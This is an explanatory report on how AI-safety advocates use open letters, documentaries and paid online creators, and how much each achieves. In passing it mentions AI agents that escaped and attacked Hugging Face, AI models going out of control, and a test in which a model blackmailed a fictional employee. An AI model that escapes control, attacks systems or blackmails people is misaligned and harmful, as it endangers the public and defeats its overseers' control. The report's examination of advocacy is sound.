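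The signature totals are not directly comparable. Anyone with an email address could sign some of the letters, while only employees of AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some letters have been open for years. The superintelligence statement has four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but the gap reflects publicity and the size of the intended audience more than which view experts prefer.

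### Famous names or a definite request

Each extra demand gives some people a reason not to sign. If a letter makes five demands, and each independently puts off a fifth of the people invited, only about a third will accept them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Organisers who want eminent signatories therefore tend to cut the text until there is little left to object to. But a minister who agrees with a vague letter may not know what to do next.

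The two letters of spring 2023 show the effect most clearly. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the pause letter, and in May he signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the second. The letters differed in their demands as well as their length. A pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next large model, while the statement called reducing the risk of extinction a priority and did not commit the company to any action.

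With the shorter statement, the Center for AI Safety wanted instead to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who worries in private may stay silent because colleagues seem unconcerned, and those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. A public list of signatories shows all of them at once that others share their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The statement worked well for this purpose, which depended more on eminent signatories than on a policy proposal.

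The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gave governments more to act on. It called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. Officials could turn each of these proposals into a bill, but few people remember them because the demand for a pause got almost all the attention.

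The Asilomar principles, which came out of the institute's 2017 conference, are among the vaguer examples. *What open letters have been written about AI safety* quotes one of them, that teams should cooperate to "avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Almost any company could sign that and believe it was already complying. But the format caught on, and Belfield counts more than a dozen sets of principles that other groups published afterwards.

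But a demand can be both specific and popular if signatories give up little by supporting it. The 2015 weapons letter called for an outright ban. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), its signatories included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the team at DeepMind, all from companies whose main business was not weapons. States had already agreed in 2013 to hold UN talks on such weapons, but Belfield credits the wider campaign by AI researchers with putting the subject firmly on the international agenda. In September 2026 ministers were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

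The superintelligence statement also attracted a broad range of signatories to a strong demand, a ban on developing superintelligence. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 names at its launch. Five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Most of them do not build AI systems, so a ban would not threaten their jobs. The statement would lift the ban after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met.

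The Pro-Human AI Declaration won broad support by adding demands instead of removing them. Its 33 principles cover children, work, family life, concentrated power and human control. They include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, endorsed it, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, ControlAI and PauseAI among its supporters. A long list can hold such a coalition together because each member finds something it badly wants and can tolerate the rest, though it is harder to tell which demands the members would fight for together.

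The Future of Life Institute released the declaration with *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely American voters in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Very few people would publicly disagree with that, so the 83% figure is poor evidence of support for the declaration's more contentious principles.

### Asking for an option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter therefore asks the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for pacing such development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

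In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi thinks three choices made the letter acceptable to so many people. It asked for preparation rather than action, used the word "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "stop", and left out how bad the outcome might be. Employees could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent, premature or merely possible. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

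Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the text clause by clause as too soft. He called "pace" a weasel word and objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Soares would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi preferred that sentence but thought "stop" would have lost many signatories. He is probably right, though nobody tested the two versions. Soares's complaint also has some merit, because a government could do what the letter asked by paying for a few years of research on verification while companies automated everything.

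OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day or so. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws borrowed its language in a document on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), writing that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That month Amodei used the phrase in the title of an essay urging companies to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the essay, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. The letter clearly supplied a useful phrase, but it is harder to say whether it changed anyone's position, because the lawmakers were also reacting to AI models that had gone out of control.

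### Letters from people who can walk out

Some letters have worked because the signatories could withhold their labour or cooperation. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the American military, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also that April, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. Belfield attributes successes like these partly to the bargaining power of AI specialists, who were scarce and hard to replace.

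Those letters had far fewer signatures than the pause letter, but they made a specific request of an organisation that depended on the signatories and could grant it. "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees with similar bargaining power over their companies, but it was addressed to the US government, which could ignore them without losing any staff.

### What happened to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute sent the pause letter to journalists under embargo, meaning they agreed to hold their stories until a set time. Somebody shared it on social media before its official release, and pranksters added false names that the institute was not yet ready to check.

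The names of Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute said both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Altman's name back on the list after the embargo ended, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also reports fake signatures from China's president, Xi Jinping, and from LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. LeCun's signature was easy to believe because he had signed two of the institute's letters in 2015.

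The institute was displaying more than 1,100 names when it stopped showing new ones until it could catch up. The best-known real signatories soon confirmed that they had signed, which limited the damage, but some people in AI told Gorrell that they no longer trusted any of the list. An organiser can avoid this by keeping the form private until release and displaying only the names of people who have replied from a known address.

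Even the total number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page now shows 31,810. The larger figure may have included names that later failed the checks. The institute also counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, but probably few of them specialised in large AI models.

The letter combined worries about machines flooding the news with propaganda, taking over all jobs, replacing humanity and taking control of civilisation, but never used the word "extinction". Its references included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known critique of language models by AI ethics researchers. Four experts whose work it cited objected to the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman also complained that an early version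 contained the false claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said in April that it was not and would not "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

Six months was also an odd length for the pause. The signatories wanted companies to use it to agree on rules that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew how to do that. The Future of Life Institute itself conceded that the policies in the letter would take longer than six months.

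### The next six months

Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023). By July, Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had launched his own AI company, xAI. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun", though the letter neither caused nor stopped the AI race.

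If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI did for a while what the letter literally asked, since it was not training a successor to GPT-4. But it was still building other things on top of GPT-4, and it had not agreed to any limit. The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable", and outsiders could not verify this one.

Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But in the same press release the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that "No new laws have passed". ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention without the letter, and the European law was already under way. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) made the more modest and more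 believable claim that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. However, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023) in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, according to *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. In March the institute had described a pause by the companies as its "central hope", so he may have revised the goal after missing it. But he could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and interviews from that spring suggest that other signatories also doubted it would happen.

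### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, carried out those interviews for a course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails (26%) and spoke to 21 signatories.

Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they studied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic worry in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Those studied did share a belief that companies were developing AI too fast.

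Their reasons for signing varied. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Several hoped to alert the public to misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, or people's emotional attachment to chatbots. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried most about human extinction. He thought even a 1% chance of it was enough reason not to build a powerful AI.

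The study is small, and its sample is far from random. People embarrassed by the letter may have ignored the email, or may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Early signatories whom the institute had approached personally could also differ from the thousands who joined later. The paper was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved how it presented them. The study can't be used to estimate what fraction of all signatories feared extinction, but a handful of clear cases is enough to show that an expert's name on the letter was not good evidence of that fear.

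### What a signature shows

People may sign an open letter because they believe every word, as Koppel seems to have done, or because they agree with its general direction and can accept the rest, as Vardi did. Others may mainly want to support colleagues. In 2026, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of its AI, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their own companies to resist similar pressure. They may have signed because of their views on autonomous weapons, to support a rival company's staff, or both.

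A signature is better evidence of what the signer believes when the text is short. A person who signs one sentence has probably read it and accepts something close to it, so Altman's signature in May 2023 is decent evidence that he thought extinction from AI was a serious possibility, or at least wanted people to believe he thought so. A signature under 33 principles is poor evidence of support for any particular one.

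A signature also means more when the signatory has something to lose, as when an employee publicly criticises an employer. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was fairly safe at Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps even helpful to a career, because Amodei signed it himself and OpenAI endorsed it. Yet almost a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

Readers can learn more from signatories' reasons than from their names, but on the first day 70 of the 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had left a public comment. Some also explained themselves elsewhere, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed any stop. Peter Wildeford of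 the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A campaigner who cited every signatory as a supporter of a pause would be wrong about at least some of them.

### What a letter can prove about expert opinion

A letter can prove that a view has serious supporters. After Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the May 2023 statement, nobody could honestly say that only outsiders worried about extinction. One expert's signature is enough to refute the claim that no expert holds a view, provided the text is short and the signature is real.

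A list of signatories can't show how common a view is, because it leaves out the people who declined, disagreed or never heard of the letter. Opponents can also publish letters, as BCS, a British professional body for computing, did in July 2023. Its signatories rejected the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords" (Fortune, 2023). Comparing the number of names on each side would mostly measure how many people each organiser could reach. The same problem arose in the summer of 2026, when a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, circulated within weeks of "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from it.

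"Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because outsiders can estimate how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers for three companies, in figures that thezvi reproduced:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
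| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The other 96% of staff did not necessarily disagree. The staff numbers include sales and office workers, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. But the table shows that only about 4% of staff signed, although "over a thousand AI company employees" sounds like a majority of the industry.

A survey suits the question better because it also records disagreement. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme for companies to pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should do so. The survey question separated support for a conditional pause from support for an immediate one, which the 2023 letter did not. But 51 is a very small sample, and a survey can be as lopsided as a letter if most of the people invited share the researchers' concerns.

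Organisers could easily make their letters more informative by publishing how many people they invited, how many refused and how many never replied, and by letting signatories mark the sentences they accept. But an organiser who wants the longest possible list has little reason to do this, since it would show how much the signatories disagree.

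## Making films about AI risk

Open letters mostly reach people who already follow the news about AI. Advocacy organisations make films, or help others make them, to reach everyone else and to help people picture a future danger.

Advocacy organisations that make films about AI risk have to choose between fiction and documentary. Fiction can show an event that has not happened, and viewers don't need to know how the technology works. But a screenwriter invented every scene, so critics can attack the least plausible one and ignore the rest. A documentary can put the head of an AI company on screen and let viewers judge their answers. That makes it harder to dismiss, but interviews explain things slowly, and AI changes so fast that the film may be out of date when it opens.

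Advocacy organisations also have to choose between commissioning a film and contributing to someone else's. An organisation that commissions a film controls the script, the release date and the closing call to action, but it has to find the money and the audience, and viewers can see whose message they are watching. An organisation that supplies interviewees to an independent director spends almost nothing and may reach a studio's audience. The director's reputation makes the message more credible, but the organisation gives up control of the edit.

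Advocates have often supplied experts for documentaries. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute appears alongside the film director James Cameron in *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, a state-backed documentary from the New Zealand Film Commission. Netflix's *AI Gone Wild*, released in October 2026, covers the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) lists among the film's interviewees a researcher from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project. The agents' behaviour in the film draws on METR's report, but the producers generated the agents' voices with AI and chose the versions they liked best.

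Filmmakers without a distributor have a harder time. Connor appealed for money in *Creating Making God a feature documentary on risks from AGI* after completing five interviews. A colleague had filmed all five without a crew, and the two wanted to hire a full one to improve the film's chances with festivals and streaming services.

### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes that it made with Stuart Russell. It opens with an executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. He demonstrates on a dummy how it kills. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing student activists and politicians from one party. At the end Russell appears as himself, warns that the technology already exists in separate pieces, and calls for action to prevent such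 weapons.

That month, the institute and its allies showed the film in Geneva during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, to diplomats who had the power to negotiate a treaty. They also put it on YouTube, where it reached a very large audience. The institute had already organised the 2015 open letter on the subject, and the film vividly showed what the signatories feared.

In December, *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a rebuttal by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre accepted that someone could build a small drone that recognised faces, but he called four assumptions that the story relied on questionable at best. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues at the institute replied in the same magazine in January 2018.

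| Scharre's objection | The makers' case | Events since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments will not mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians in huge numbers | Armies will want cheap autonomous weapons, which can also kill civilians | Russia and Ukraine have built small attack drones by the million, and UN investigators found that Russian operators hunted civilians around Kherson. People steered most of these drones |
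| Defences will work | Nobody has a cheap, reliable defence against a large swarm | Nets and jamming stop many drones in Ukraine, but both armies now fly some by fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect |
| Governments can keep military weapons from terrorists | Weapons made in bulk reach the black market | Armed groups have mostly adapted drones that anyone can buy |
| Terrorists cannot organise attacks on that scale | Autonomy lets a few people launch thousands of weapons | Nobody has carried out an attack like the one in the film |

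The film's makers were right that small, cheap drones would change warfare and endanger civilians. Scharre has been right so far about the film's central event, a swarm that picks out thousands of victims by face. The war in Ukraine is an imperfect test because a human pilot can usually attack with only one drone at a time, and the film shows what could happen without that limit.

The dispute also shows a drawback of using fiction. Scharre thought autonomous weapons deserved serious debate, but he spent his article on the film's plot. An interview with Russell about the same weapons would have given him much less to attack, though far fewer people would have watched it.

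### Where "The AI Doc" came from

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* began with an approach from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology and is best known for its part in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media. The week after Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang won Oscars in March 2023 for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" asked them what they knew about AI, Kwan recalls in *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview published by the film's distributor, Focus Features. In the center's podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, he identifies the two as its hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the center.

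Kwan and Wang recruited Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell to direct. Harris, Raskin and a third co-founder, Randima Fernando, appear in the film. Harris has no financial stake in its success, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The center helped to start the film, supplied interviewees and later built a campaign around it, but the film was the work of producers and directors with their own reputations.

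It is less clear who paid for the production. Focus Features, part of Universal, acquired worldwide rights in October 2024. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) mentions funding from groups such as Open Society and the Ford Foundation but gives no evidence, so this can't be treated as established. In the podcast and the distributor's interview, the producers explain who had the idea for the film but not who invested in it.

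They had hoped to finish in about a year, but it took almost three. Ted Tremper, the producer in charge of finding interviewees, sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Those six people gradually led him to others. He held background conversations with over 100 people, including confidential sources from every leading laboratory, and the team interviewed more than 40 people on camera. The transcripts ran to over 3,300 pages.

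### From fear to hope to the chief executives

Roher, the film's main character, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He first meets people who fear the worst, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advises against having children, according to Fortune (2026). Roher's pregnant wife then asks him to find some hope, and he talks to enthusiasts such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He tries to reconcile the two groups, and finally questions the people who run the AI companies.

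Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic agreed to interviews. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk accepted but never appeared. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that when Roher asked Altman to promise that everything would be fine, Altman answered, "That is impossible". An advocacy organisation could hardly have filmed that scene itself, because Altman had much less reason to sit down with a campaigner than with an Oscar-winning director.

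The producers expected any news in the film to go out of date, so they concentrated on how the technology works and on the commercial race behind it. Tremper wanted the film to make sense to viewers who knew nothing about AI, and says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, followed it.

### How many people saw it

The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. It took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its opening weekend, or $822 per cinema, according to The Numbers' box-office page, *The AI Doc*. Takings fell 61% the next weekend. The total after two weeks was $1,271,825, which at about $12 a ticket means roughly 106,000 people, or one American in 3,200.

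Most of the audience probably saw the film later. It was available to watch at home from 14 April, then streamed on Peacock, and reached Netflix on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That figure counts people with access to the film, and far fewer may have watched it.

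The 100 million views claimed for *Slaughterbots* are not comparable with ticket sales. Some platforms count a view after a few seconds, while most people who bought a ticket for *The AI Doc* presumably watched all 104 minutes.

### The campaign around the film

Near the end, the film lists ways for viewers to get involved and shows a QR code that links to a website. The Center for Humane Technology wrote a discussion guide for friends and families. In the week of release, the center asked readers of *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* to join the Human Movement, its new campaign for a different approach to AI. When the film reached Netflix, the center asked supporters to recommend it to five people and host a screening. Other groups also promoted the film, including MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, which put up a banner on its website.

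The campaign's demands are less alarming than those some of the film's interviewees would make. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page, *The AI Doc*, sets out seven principles that cover testing, legal liability, human well-being, work, rights, international limits and the balance of power. None of them mentions extinction. The campaign's allies include the Center for AI Safety and Fairplay, a group concerned with children. A sign-up, like a signature on an open letter that makes many demands, is therefore poor evidence that the film persuaded anyone of Yudkowsky's argument.

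This arrangement helped the center. A studio paid to distribute the film, critics reviewed it as a film rather than as campaign material, and the center had something ready for viewers to do. But the arrangement also made the film's independence easier to question.

### The charge of false balance

Reviews were mostly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* sums up the critics' consensus as "a balanced inquiry". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, thought people needed to talk about AI far more often. But Screen Daily's reviewer (2026) thought the film lacked perspective and inquisitiveness, and the headline of TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) called it an "unproductive both-sides documentary".

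The most detailed attack came from the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accused the film of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A standard example is a programme that gives equal time and respect to a climate scientist and someone who denies global warming. Weiss-Blatt considers predictions of extinction baseless, so in her view placing Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li makes him look more credible than he should.

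This charge requires evidence that clearly favours one side. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has comparable records for machines that do not exist yet. Weiss-Blatt also contrasts a distinguished scientist with "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic" but leaves out Yoshua Bengio, who is as distinguished as any of the film's sceptics and shares the worry about extinction. The film could still be too gentle with everyone, and several of the reviewers Weiss-Blatt quotes say it is.

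The objections to particular claims are stronger. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, agrees that nobody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and built a situation that made blackmail the likely result. Both can be right, because people can push a model towards a choice without training it or telling it to choose that way. But viewers needed to know about the set-up. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided better evidence that AI agents can do serious harm without anyone asking them to, and a film made today could use it instead.

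Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and adviser to ControlAI, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt points out that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. This is only a partial rebuttal, because those laws mainly govern what companies do with their products, and Leahy was talking about development. But California and New York had passed laws on the developers of the most advanced models before the film opened, so his comparison, a popular slogan, was less accurate than it used to be.

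The third claim is from the journalist Karen Hao, who warns that data centres could leave people short of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that Hao had to correct a figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. In Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion. Data centres are therefore a small part of that county's problem, but the comparison doesn't rule out shortages in a particular town. Hao criticises AI companies for harms they already cause, so if her warning is wrong, the error does not come from the people in the film who warn of extinction.

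Weiss-Blatt also objects to how the film presents Harris, who seems to stand between the pessimists and the enthusiasts and gradually becomes its guide. By her account, the Future of Life Institute gave his center $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview with Harris and Roher, introduces Harris as a leading AI safety advocate. For anyone judging the campaign, this is the most serious of the criticisms. An advocate can summarize a debate fairly, but the film should have disclosed, if only in a caption, that Harris was a participant in it.

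Before the review appeared, the producers said they had tried to present each view in a way its holders would recognise, and had asked every interviewee how a documentary about AI could go wrong. Raskin thought both optimists and pessimists would find their case well made. This explanation answers the charge that the film favoured one camp, but not the complaint that it left false or incomplete statements uncorrected.

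### An interviewee who felt misled

Emily Bender, a linguist well known for criticising large language models, agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to help his audience make sense of the discussion about AI. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026), she and her co-author conclude that he instead let "doomers" and "boosters" take turns to impress him without checking what they told him. Muldowney and Bender add that most of the experts seemed to come from *Time*'s 2023 list of influential people in AI.

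They also noticed that Roher appears to seek out a new group of people to help him choose between fear and hope, but many of the clips in that part come from interviews used earlier. Editing therefore partly created the journey that viewers follow. Documentary makers often do this, but it matters more when the director's changes of mind are the film's main argument.

Bender's experience is a warning for safety organisations too. A director may interview an expert for two hours, then use two minutes of the footage alongside people the expert considers reckless, to support a conclusion the expert rejects. Interviewees can ask beforehand to check their quotations for factual errors, and can make their own recording of the interview. They can rarely expect control over the final cut, and giving it to them would make the film less credible.

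### "Ghost in the Machine"

Bender also appears in Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which opened at Sundance a day earlier, and Bender much prefers it. Both directors became interested in AI after using it to generate pictures or video. Roher was impressed and frightened, while Veatch was horrified by racist and sexist results and by OpenAI's lack of interest in them. She then studied the history of the field, including the links between early statistics and eugenics, and the harm today's systems do to workers and the environment.

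| | *The AI Doc* | *Ghost in the Machine* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 104 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Interviewees | More than 40 | About 36 |
| Main concern | What powerful AI may do | The ideas behind AI and the harm it already does |
| Approach | A father's personal search | A historical essay |
| American distributor | Focus Features | ITVS, which supports public television |
| Favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | 86% of 57 | 75% of 20 |
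| Average rating there | 7.4 out of 10 | 7.4 out of 10 |

Inverse's *Robot Overlord Watch* considered Veatch's argument about eugenics her most original contribution, but found that her essay style limited it. *The AI Doc* had the famous interviewees and the bigger release, while *Ghost in the Machine* relies more on smaller-scale distribution. Its website directs people to a public television channel on YouTube and invites them to host screenings.

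The films repeat the split between AI safety and AI ethics, and show how much the choice of experts shapes a documentary. A viewer who saw only Veatch's film would probably think of AI as an old injustice in a new form, while one who saw only Roher's would probably think of it as a race that might end in disaster.

### Do such films change what viewers believe?

Harris and Raskin wanted a film that would do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear war. More than 100 million people watched that television drama in 1983, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Harris connects the drama with the 1987 arms treaty. It may well have affected Reagan, but Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power before the treaty, and surveys found little immediate change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. Kwan has also pointed out that nuclear war has one obvious worst case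 to film, while AI has many.

Studies of climate films provide better evidence. In 2004 Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* were more worried about climate change than those who had not. But only about a tenth of adults had seen it, and some may have gone because they were already worried. The psychologist Jessica Nolan questioned people before and after they watched the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. She reported in 2010 that they knew more and worried more afterwards, and were more willing to cut their emissions, but a month later this willingness had not reliably led to action. The economist Grant Jacobsen reported in 2011 that purchases of carbon offsets rose by about half near cinemas that showed the same film, but he found little sign of an effect a year later.

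AI films may similarly raise concern for some weeks and then lose their influence. If so, the center was sensible to ask viewers to sign up as soon as the film ended. The producers' own evidence is anecdotal. One pupil at a school screening in Salt Lake City, who used ChatGPT heavily, said the film made him question how he was using it.

A film-maker could learn much more from a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit people who had not seen the film, ask for their views, then send half of them a free link to it and the other half a documentary on something else. The next day and again three months later, they would ask both groups the same questions about the chance of a catastrophe, support for particular laws, and some facts. One factual question could be whether the blackmail experiment was designed to produce blackmail, which would test Weiss-Blatt's claim that the film misleads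 people. They could also count how many people in each group wrote to a politician.

The trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a law from 50% to 55%. If only 40% of those who received the link watched the film, the average difference between the groups would shrink from five percentage points to two, and each group would need about 9,800 people. Paying people to finish the film would be cheaper, but they would be less like an ordinary Netflix audience.

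Makers could also test the edit before release by showing some audiences the frightening interviews first and others the hopeful ones first, then comparing their answers. The producers of *The AI Doc* held test screenings with strangers, so this would have added little cost.

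## Paying online creators and buying advertising

In 2025 and 2026, AI safety groups started paying for videos by YouTubers, who can put out a video about AI in days to an audience that already trusts them. *The AI Doc*, by comparison, took almost three years to make. ControlAI had good reason to pay, since all the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to a Washington Post story reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million.

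Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who appears in *The AI Doc*, decided that there were plenty of findings about how AI can evade human control but too few people who could explain them to the public. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, to recruit creators and "build the amplifier network".

The public was worried about AI by then, but mostly about things other than existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as extremely important. If so, a campaign mostly has to make people care more about a danger they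 already partly believe in, and view counts are a poor measure of whether it has done that.

### Four ways to pay for a message

| Method | Who controls the message | What the audience needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsoring one video | Creator and sponsor, as their contract divides it | That someone paid, and who |
| Training creators | The creator, within the programme's rules | Who paid for the training or lodging |
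| Funding production | The creator, once the funder has picked the project | Who funds the channel |
| Buying advertisements | The organisation | Who the advertiser is |

Sponsorship contracts vary widely. Green said he wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions, and his personal channel also carried unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. In September 2026, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described a much more restrictive offer. A lobbying firm that would not name its client wanted her to say that AI would soon destroy humanity, and it had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. She refused, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). She did not identify the firm, so her account is not evidence against any particular safety group.

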